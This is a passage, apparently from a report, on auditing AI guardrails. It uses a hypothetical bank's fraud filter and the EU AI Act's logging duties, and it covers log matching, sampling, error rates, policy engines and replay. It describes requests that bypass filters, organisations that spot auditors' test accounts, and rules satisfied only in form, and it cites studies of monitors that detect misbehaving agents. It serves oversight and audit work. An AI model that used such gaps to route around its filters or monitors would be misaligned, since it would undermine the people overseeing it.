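The filter's log and the supplier's bill can show the same total even when some calls bypassed the filter. Suppose the log has 1,000,000 entries and the supplier billed the bank for 1,000,000 calls. If the filter blocked 4,000 messages, they never reached the model. Only 996,000 of the billed calls can have come through the filter, so the other 4,000 must have gone around it. The auditor should therefore match individual requests. Every call to the model should have a filter entry, and every filter entry without a call should be a message that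 the filter blocked.

Some harmless differences will remain. One message can lead to several calls, such as when the model uses a tool and then writes its reply. CloudTrail also creates a second event when the model finishes streaming an answer, and AWS warns that counting both events overstates the number of calls. An auditor who counted both might conclude that half of the bank's calls had skipped the filter. The second event includes the first one's request identifier, so software can pair them.

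Dai and colleagues found that this kind of comparison works well. Their test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between each harness and its model. They fixed their rules in advance and tested on runs with a model they hadn't used before. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were short coding tasks in an environment the researchers controlled. A bank's systems would be messier, but the auditor would have the simpler task of finding calls with no matching entry.

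In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao turns this into a claim that someone can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval for that recipient and attachment. The auditor then compares the agent's log with the logs of the server that issues approvals and the gateway that delivers the mail.

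| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three logs agree, and the approval came first | Complied |
| Second | The user clicked "confirm" in the chat, but the approval server has no approval | Violated the policy |
| Third | The firm lost the approval server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The mail gateway delivered it from a shared account, but the agent's log doesn't list it | Undecidable |

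The second email alone disproves the firm's claim if the approval server's log is complete. To prove the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to an approval. Even then, the records wouldn't show whether the approvers understood what they were approving.

### Sampling and test requests

If the auditor can't match every request, a random sample can still put a limit on how many skipped the filter. Let p be the share of requests that skip it. The chance that one randomly chosen request went through the filter is 1 − p, and the chance that all of n requests did is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one that skipped, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives:

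```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
```

If 0.1% of requests skip the filter, n is 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 requests.

| Share that skips the filter | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If all 2,995 sampled requests went through the filter, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of requests skip it. At a bank with a million requests a week, almost 1,000 could still go unchecked each week. A fraudster who discovers the gap will also use it deliberately, so last week's share of unchecked requests may not predict next week's.

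The auditor could sample real requests from the supplier's or the network's list and look up each one in the filter's log. The bank should hand over a checkpoint of its log before it learns which requests are in the sample. Otherwise it could add any missing entries first.

The auditor could also send test requests containing text the filter should block and a detail only the auditor knows, such as an invented reference number. If a request gets through, the auditor looks for its log entry. An entry with a low score means the filter ran but misjudged the request, while a missing entry suggests that the request bypassed the filter or that the log is incomplete.

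The calculation applies to test requests only if they resemble a random sample of the bank's traffic, including its different apps, times of day and types of customer. An auditor who used only the new phone app could send 100,000 messages and never discover the problem with the old one. If the auditor knew about the old app, a single message from it would probably reveal the problem. It therefore makes sense to ask for a list of every route and test each one, and also to sample at random in case the list is incomplete.

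The bank must also be unable to recognise the auditor's requests. A group of new accounts with no transactions, all connecting from the same office, would be easy to spot. A dishonest bank could filter only those accounts' messages and still pass every test. Volunteers with ordinary accounts would be harder to identify. Sampling real requests afterwards largely avoids this problem, because the bank has already handled them by then.

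### Records that can answer a legal question

Even a complete log may lack the information needed to answer a legal question. In the July 2026 report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about a particular event only if it sorts events into the relevant legal categories and shows the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of information came from another.

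His main example involves an information barrier, which stops confidential knowledge in one part of a company from reaching another. One AI agent is allowed to read files about a planned deal that isn't yet public, and a second is allowed to send messages to the company's traders. The log shows that the first agent read a file and the second sent a message, both of which the company's rules permitted. The barrier failed only if something from the file ended up in the message. To establish this, the record would have to label the file as confidential and the traders as people who mustn't receive it, and trace the information from the file to the traders.

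Janssen applies the same reasoning to three other questions:

| Question | What a plain list of actions lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's controlled systems? | Labels for the type of data and for where it went |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | When the authority began and ended, and what it covered |

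The argument is convincing but follows almost directly from its definitions, since nobody can read an answer from a record that doesn't contain the necessary facts. In practice, recording those facts is difficult. A summary may use information from a file without a link back to it, and a person may retype something from one screen into another. Janssen acknowledges both problems and also notes that a record can have all the right labels and still be false.

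He has planned an experiment with three panels of experts who would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would see only a log of actions, another would also see where information came from, and the third would have the legal labels as well. If the first panel did as well as the third, his criterion would be wrong or trivial. He had not yet recruited anyone at the time of the report, so we don't know how much the extra information would help real auditors.

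### Several agents and several companies

Suppose the bank's assistant asks a courier company's agent to deliver the new card. The bank logs its approval of the address at 10:02:14, but the courier logs the order at 10:01:58. The courier may have acted before the bank approved the address, or one of the clocks may be wrong. If the two companies also use different identifiers for the request, an auditor may not be able to tell that the entries belong together.

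*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every party keep its own records and pass along a shared identifier with each request. The courier would record the order it received, and an auditor could compare that record with what the bank's agent reported sending. An existing web standard can carry such an identifier between companies, but according to the paper, it would need to be extended to show who is acting for whom and with what permission.

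Companies can't yet rely on a common standard for logs that show safeguards were applied to every request. In July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. A second version of the draft appeared in September as an individual proposal.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that audit methods work fairly well inside one organisation but break down between organisations, where nobody holds all the records. Solozobov, who is more pessimistic, lists six kinds of evidence an investigator needs about a decision. He judges that simple rule-based software produces five of them automatically, while systems of several cooperating agents produce none. These are his own ratings, not measurements, and he thinks extra logging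 could partly recover two of the six.

### The privacy cost

A log that keeps customers' exact words to a bank's assistant would be valuable to a thief, because customers mention debts, illnesses and family quarrels. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete log can also contain the model's intermediate reasoning and any personal data it retrieved. Chakraborty's method for finding calls without a guardrail carries the same risk, because it searches logs that contain the full requests and responses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends logging selectively and restricting access, and finds that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite.

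The bank could encrypt each message, store it separately, and put only its hash in the log. It could then delete the message after a month without breaking the hash chain. The hash should also cover a secret random value, since otherwise someone could guess short messages such as "block my card" and check whether the hashes match. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator reveal them one at a time.

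Once the text is deleted, the auditor can no longer rerun the classifier to check a score, but checking whether any message skipped the filter requires much less information. The auditor needs each message's identifier, the time and perhaps the route it took, and the model supplier can provide these without revealing anything the customer wrote.

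## Does running the declared safeguards mean that users were protected?

If the bank ran its declared fraud filter on every message last week and kept complete records, it complied with its configuration. The auditor still has to measure the filter's errors to find out how well it protected customers.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an honest message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it lets through. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) defines two common measures based on these errors. For the bank's filter, they are:

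```
precision = frauds blocked / all messages blocked
recall    = frauds blocked / all frauds attempted
```

The table below uses invented figures for 100,000 messages, of which 200 are attempted frauds.

| Filter blocks scores above | Frauds blocked | Frauds missed | Honest messages blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 1,996 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 60 | 499 | 22% | 70% |
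| 0.9 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 44% | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares 1,896 honest messages but lets through 100 more frauds. The 0.5 threshold is better if a missed fraud does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. The configuration file contains the threshold but not the harm from either kind of error.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the filter protected users. The filter classifies 97.98% of messages correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.78% at 0.9, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.80%, because only 0.20% of messages should be blocked. An auditor should ask for both the share of harmful messages the filter misses and the share of harmless messages it blocks.

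Even a good filter has low precision when fraud is rare. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways to detect misbehaving AI agents. The best detector, a model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the misbehaving agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test, 8.1% of agents misbehaved, so about 40% of the alerts were false. If only 0.2% had misbehaved, the same as the share of frauds in the table, about 97% of the alerts would have been false.

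The bank can estimate its false positives by reviewing the messages it blocked. False negatives are much harder to count, because they look like ordinary traffic in the log until a customer notices the theft.

### Measured errors

Two guardrails that a hospital might install for the same purpose can make very different errors, even when each runs exactly as declared. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small open model from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

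Blocking can also remove help that people need. Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that already handled most of the dangerous questions well. Unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for answers that were both safe and useful, such as those directing the person to a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. Another model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

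Exact rules can also reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applied formally checked rules to the tool calls of customer service agents, and task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, with most of the loss in retail tasks. Completion was 70.9% when the agents also received feedback from the guardrail.

### Unfamiliar subjects, languages and inputs

A guardrail that works well in general tests may work badly at a bank. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on six public sets of general prompts and on a new set about finance, medicine and law. One of its examples is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading investors.

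They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Guardrail | General prompts | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard, first version (Meta) | 69.7 | 59.3 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 |

ExpGuard is the researchers' own model, and they trained it on data produced much like the new test's, so its lead isn't independent evidence. The other guardrails in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what these companies offer now. Still, anyone choosing between ShieldGemma and Llama Guard on general scores would have seen almost no difference, even though one was far worse on specialised prompts.

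Guardrails can also work less well in some languages than in others. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on conversations in English and ten African languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that applies whatever written policy it receives, had an F1 score of 97.3 in English. Its score fell to 84.9 when the conversation was in an African language, and to 78.3 when the policy was also in that language. The larger 120b version fell from 95.1 to 52.0. PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail, did not get worse, but it scored only 58.3 in English. The researchers used machine translation, so translation errors may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because they discarded poor translations.

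In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested how well five open systems could, in eleven languages, tell harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. The system did worse than a native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Two of the three researchers work for an online safety company, which may benefit from such findings, but the study used public test sets that others can check.

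A single threshold can also have different effects in different languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied a model that made decisions only when it was confident enough. Keeping its errors within 5% required a threshold of 0.52 in English, but thresholds from 0.44 to 0.94 in other languages. These were general classification tasks, not safety checks, but a bank that tuned its fraud filter only on English messages could well have the same problem.

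Even the language a policy is written in can change a guardrail's verdict. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study, tested guardrails on the same answers for asylum seekers, with the same policy written in English or Farsi. One guardrail, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for between 22 and 32 of every 60 answers, depending on which model had written them. Another, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score that much, but it tended to be more lenient than the human reviewer.

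Guardrails may also do better on published tests than on new cases. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the accuracy of the top-scoring model of ten fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, while another model's fell by only 6.5 points. The first model may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new ones may have been harder.

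Honest users can run into the same problem when their tasks change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a guardrail's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new kinds of task, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. The bank should therefore test the filter again if it adds mortgage advice to its assistant, even if the configuration hasn't changed.

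### When every step is allowed

Some harms come from a series of actions. A thief with a stolen password might change a customer's phone number on Monday, change her address on Tuesday and order a new card on Wednesday. Honest customers do all of these things, so a rule that checks each request separately is unlikely to stop any of them.

The same is true of harm between people. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is harmless if a child's older sibling is planning a surprise present, and alarming if the sender is an adult the child doesn't know. A filter that reads only the message treats both cases the same way.

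Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies that take earlier steps into account. They define each policy as a function:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Here j identifies the policy and A the agent. P_i is the agent's path, the i steps it has completed, with their inputs and outputs. s* is the action it proposes next. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, and might show that one of them has read confidential data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Software calculates this probability before the action happens, so it can still block the action or ask a person.

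One of their policies guards against data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level. If the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the policy divides the highest level among the sources the agent has read so far by the highest level on the scale. For any other action, the result is 0.

Suppose the bank's scale goes up to 4 and the assistant is about to email the courier company. If the assistant has read only the branch's opening hours, at level 1, the email scores 0.25. If it has also read a customer's loan file, at level 3, the same email scores 0.75, and the bank could require an employee to approve it. The policy doesn't check whether the email contains anything from the loan file, so it will also delay harmless emails.

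Ordinary access control, by contrast, often depends only on who is acting and the type of action. The bank could write a Cedar policy that includes the condition "has read a loan file", but other software would have to track that fact and supply it.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of n policies into the probability that the action violates at least one:

```
v = 1 - (1 - π_1)(1 - π_2)...(1 - π_n)
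```

With ten policies that each return 0.1, v is about 0.65. The researchers acknowledge that the software might therefore block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent, which is often doubtful because an email that leaks a loan file, for example, probably breaks several rules at once.

A bigger problem is that the individual results aren't yet real probabilities. Nobody has shown that 75% of emails with a result of 0.75 are leaks. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem and say that solving it would require many recorded cases that someone had judged to be violations or not. Their paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, whose product it describes.

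These policies can also miss harmful sequences. The thief's three requests might arrive in separate conversations that the software doesn't connect, and an agent that can write and run its own code might act without the software detecting it.

### From "reasonable" to a condition

Laws often use words such as "reasonable" to cover situations nobody foresaw, but software needs more definite conditions. If a law required the bank to take reasonable care before sending a card to a new address, for example, the bank might turn this into the condition "an employee has approved the address".

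After a theft, a court might ask whether the customer's password had just changed, whether other stolen cards had gone to the same address, and how long the employee had spent on the request. The condition doesn't check any of these things. It delays a customer who has moved back in with her parents, and it doesn't stop a thief if the employee is careless. It also stays the same when thieves change their methods, even though new methods can make care that was reasonable in January inadequate by June.

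More of a safeguard's purpose can be lost when someone writes its condition as code. In one policy that Kaptein and colleagues outline, a high-risk agent can't take an external action unless a human approval appears earlier in its path. Under a literal reading, one approved email would permit every later email in the same task. Another policy requires a check for personal data before the agent uses such data but, as outlined, doesn't require the agent to pass the check. These are short summaries, and a working version would presumably be stricter, but an auditor should look for such gaps.

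The bank could instead leave "reasonable" in an ordinary-language policy and have a model apply the policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written policies to 1,000 conversations. The model had to list every rule that a conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5 did this for 54.0% of conversations when the rules were independent of one another, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text.

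This is a strict test, since most conversations broke about six rules and the bank may only need to know whether to block a message. Newer models may also do better. But the results suggest that exceptions, which are common in law, cause errors. Accuracy also depends on how the software presents the policy. On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the whole list right for 2.0% of conversations when it read the full policy, and for 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged.

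General rules can also miss dangers specific to a group of users. The Mozilla.ai study gives the example of advising someone to contact their home country's embassy. This is sensible for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose a political asylum seeker to persecution by the government they fled.

If auditors check only the file, companies have an incentive to meet its requirements without preventing the harm it is meant to address. The bank could give one employee 300 address changes an hour to approve, or 12 seconds for each, and the log would still show full compliance. Kaptein and colleagues make a similar point about the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, writing that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy "the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

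A badly chosen measure can create the same incentive. Sabadin and colleagues found that if a company reports only false positives, the language its system reads worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that rarely flags Polish text will rarely block honest Polish-speaking customers, but it won't stop many Polish-speaking fraudsters either.

### Rebuilding the safeguards to test them

A company can comply with a prose policy while neglecting its purpose just as easily as it can with a versioned configuration. But an auditor can run the configuration, unlike the prose policy. If the bank supplies Wednesday's configuration and the software that used it, the auditor can rebuild the filter and test it on new cases.

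The auditor could write 200 fraudulent messages and several thousand honest ones, including some in Polish and some about mortgages. Because the auditor knows which are which, they can find false negatives that can't be found from the bank's log. The filter needs to score each message only once, and the auditor can then count the errors at 0.5, 0.9 or any other threshold. The auditor can also act out the thief's three days of requests and see whether anything stops them.

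If the filter catches 180 of the 200 frauds, its recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For a group of only 50 Polish frauds, the margin would be about 8 points. These margins cover only chance, not differences between the auditor's frauds and those of real thieves, so it makes sense to include frauds that customers have reported in the test.

To replay the bank's system accurately, the auditor needs more than the main configuration file:

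| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All configuration files and the code that uses them | Defaults, limits and error handling may be in the code |
| The exact version of each classifier or judge model | The same threshold or policy can have different effects with another version |
| The main model's version and settings | It writes the replies and chooses the tool calls |
| The system prompt, earlier conversation and retrieved documents | They change what the models read |
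| The tools, or simulated copies | A test payment must not move real money |
| Other data the rules used, such as fraud flags | The same rule can give a different result a day later |

The effect of retrieved documents on guardrails is easy to overlook. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding these documents to guardrails' input changed their verdicts on users' messages in 10.9% of cases on average, and on models' answers in 8.4%.

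Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result) so that auditors can reproduce past decisions. If the bank uses a model as a judge, they would treat the model's verdict as one more recorded step. An auditor could then confirm that the software blocked the message because the judge returned "yes", but might not get a "yes" when running the judge again.

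Random variation makes a single replay weak evidence. If a judge model wrongly allows a particular fraud 10% of the time, one replay has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and even ten replays have a 35% chance. The auditor should repeat important cases many times and report how often each result occurred. For the same reason, one replay that differs from the log doesn't prove that the bank falsified it.

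Replay is also much less reliable when another company hosts the model and changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how large the effect can be. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold.

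In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Out of 100,000 harmless messages, about 15,000 would be wrongly blocked instead of 1,000, with no change to the configuration file. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so testing only the ranking would not have revealed the problem. Updating the main model wouldn't have this effect on a filter that reads only the customer's text, but an update from the filter's own supplier could change how it behaves.

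If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can test only its replacement, and the results may not apply to last week's customers. If the bank runs the classifier itself, it can avoid this problem by keeping a copy. For a hosted model, it would need the supplier to keep the old version available or let the auditor test it privately.

The bank can also run the same tests itself before and after a model changes. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought false positives back to the target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. With 1,000 stored harmless messages, a rise like the one in their worst case would be obvious, because the number blocked would go from about 10 to about 150. The bank would also need a stored set of known frauds to find out whether the filter had begun to miss more fraud.

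## What does the EU AI Act require to be recorded and disclosed?

An auditor who wants to reconstruct the safeguards a company had in place last week needs files, logs and software that the company may not want to hand over. The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep such records and show them to public authorities. None of its record-keeping duties explicitly requires a company to record which version of a guardrail was in force, but there is a good argument, based on the Act's more general wording, that some companies will have to do so.

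### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties on documentation, logging and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

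Most ordinary chatbots fit neither description, so the logging duty in Article 12 does not apply to them. The bank's assistant answers questions and replaces lost cards, which Annex III does not list. The annex's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud filter doesn't make the assistant high-risk either. For products, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that a feature used only for assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

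Classification under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by EPD, a network of democracy organisations, argues that this makes it hard to classify even tools for targeting political adverts as high-risk. But a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by relabelling a system. If the bank turned its general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, Article 25 would treat the bank as the provider of a high-risk system.

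Ordinary chatbots still have some disclosure duties, though these do not concern guardrails. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content in a machine-readable format. The grace period for marking content from older systems ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Recruitment is a clearer case. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a system that extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist. The system is high-risk even though a person makes the final decision.

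Suppose our hypothetical bank buys a hiring tool like this from a software company, the tool's provider. One of the tool's guardrails deletes references to health and religion from each CV before the model processes it. For a week in March 2028, an engineer at the software company switches off the deletion of health references. That week, the tool gives a low score to an applicant whose CV mentions her cancer treatment.

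### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use is listed in Annex III, including the hiring tool, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

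The Act doesn't specify whether a new guardrail setting counts as a significant change in design. Changing one threshold probably wouldn't, but replacing the classifier and all the approval rules might. An authority could need the tool's version history to decide whether a change was significant, and therefore whether the provider had to keep that history.

The table shows how close each duty comes to requiring a record of the guardrail version.

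| Duty | Provision | Names the guardrail version? | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 11, Annex IV | No | The system's version, versions of relevant software, and relevant changes |
| Logging | Article 12 | No | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications |
| Keeping logs | Articles 19 and 26(6) | No | The automatic logs, for at least six months |
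| Monitoring after sale | Article 72 | No | Performance data that show whether the system still complies |
| Access for authorities | Articles 21 and 74 | No | Documentation and logs, with source code as a last resort |

### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must write it before the system goes on the market and keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software, the system's architecture, its human oversight measures, and dated and signed test reports. The provider must also describe relevant changes over the system's life. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

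A guardrail is software, so the list of software versions should include the program that cleans the CVs, but it might not include the settings file that the program reads. The provider could truthfully list "CV cleaner 3.2" for the whole of March, whether the health rule was on or off.

The duty to describe relevant changes is more promising, because switching off a protection against discrimination seems clearly relevant. But the annex covers only changes that the provider makes. If the bank had switched off the rule itself through an administrator's page, the change might not be recorded in the provider's documentation. Even complete documentation describes the system only in general, so an auditor could not learn from it which settings applied to one applicant's CV on Wednesday morning.

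Annex IV also covers changes that the provider plans in advance. For example, the provider could state that a filter's threshold may vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and attach the configuration file and its hash. An auditor could then check automatically whether the live settings had stayed within that range. The Act allows this but doesn't require it.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail by using a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. The European Union extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up. It is unknown whether the form will have room for guardrail settings.

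The provider may also lack information about its suppliers' models. Punzi and colleagues warn that a company building on someone else's model can struggle to get the technical evidence it needs to show compliance, although it remains responsible for the finished system. Article 25 requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The hiring tool's provider could use the agreement to demand notice whenever the supplier changes its model or filters. The article doesn't list such notices among the required terms, so a small provider dealing with a large supplier may not get them.

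### Logging

Article 12 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" automatic logging throughout their life. The logging must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article doesn't mention guardrails, settings or thresholds.

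The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. The database affects the outcome much as a configuration does, since the same face can match in one database and not in another. Because the legislators required this kind of detail for only one type of system, a provider could argue that recording guardrail versions is optional.

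The best argument against that provider is that switching off the health rule was probably a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Switching off the rule was unplanned, and it probably affected compliance, because the provider would have relied on the rule to reduce the risk of discrimination. The log should therefore be able to capture the change, most obviously by recording the configuration's version or hash.

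This argument has limits. A single entry reading "health rule off, 6 March, 09:14" might satisfy Article 12, even if no version is recorded beside each applicant's score. An auditor could work out which scores the change affected, but only if every server switched at the same moment. The argument also doesn't cover planned changes, such as moving a threshold within a range the provider had already described. And a log of settings alone would not show that a change was "substantial", because by Janssen's criterion a record can be used to answer a legal question only if it contains the facts that the legal category depends on.

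Another problem is that the words "technically allow for", read literally, require only that a system be able to keep logs, so a deployer might switch the logging off. An authority would probably reject this reading, because no one can monitor a system from logs that don't exist. But the article would have been clearer if it had required the logs themselves.

Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists them among checks that could show compliance. It places them under human oversight and takes the idea from a professional manual for auditors. The paper presents its list as one workable interpretation, which others may replace. An authority could well decide that a log anyone can edit is poor evidence, but a provider could fairly reply that Article 12 sets no such standard.

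### How long companies must keep logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

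The payments example in Mavračić's Policy Cards keeps 90 days of logs, which is less than half the six months (181 to 184 days) that the Act sets as the minimum for high-risk systems. The example still passes the validator, which compares the retention period only with the interval between reviews, so 14 days would pass too.

As it stands, the card probably does not violate the AI Act, because the agent starts payments through a British system and Annex III does not list payments. But if someone copied the card's 90-day setting into a hiring tool, the validator would still accept it, even with the required reference to a clause of the Act.

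Suppose the applicant with cancer learns in July, four months after her rejection, that the tool may have used her medical history, and complains. The log of her score would be gone under the 90-day setting, but an investigator could still read it under the six-month minimum.

A programmer could fix the validator by adding a rule that rejects any high-risk system that keeps its logs for less than 184 days. The company would have to declare correctly whether its system is high-risk, but the check could otherwise be automatic. The duty also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which would be much harder to check automatically. If most complaints about hiring arrive after eight months, 184 days would satisfy the new rule but might still be too short.

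### Two draft standards

Technical standards could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, though authorities can still challenge them.

Two standards on logging were still drafts in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that specification to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

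| | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies |
| Stage reached by June 2026 | Consultation of national standards bodies, from 28 May | Final draft |
| Expected European publication | 30 May 2027 | 14 June 2027 |

A later listing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also shows the international standard as a final draft. If both bodies meet the listed dates, providers of hiring tools will have about six months between publication and when their duties begin.

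CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. An auditor would check much the same thing. The hiring tool's logs probably could not support that check without showing whether the health rule was on.

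However, this is only a definition, and it refers to the version of the system, not of each guardrail. A provider might treat the guardrail's settings as part of the system's version and give every new setting a new version number. Or it might treat them as adjustable options within a single version, in which case the hiring tool would have conformed to its version all week, with or without the health rule.

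The draft's definition of an "event" could also help with coverage because it includes an expected change that does not happen. If the tool should clean every CV before scoring it, a CV that reaches the model without cleaning could count as an event. But as noted earlier, software that bypasses the filter may also bypass the log. Under the draft, providers choose which events to log, following its requirements, and must keep reassessing that choice.

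CEN's draft bases the retention period for logs partly on the potential harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify it and trace its cause. For the hiring tool, this might mean keeping logs for well over six months, because rejected applicants often learn about discrimination late or never.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that prompt logging under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The draft also has a section on monitoring the logging software itself for anomalies. Such monitoring could reveal that a log had suddenly stopped receiving entries.

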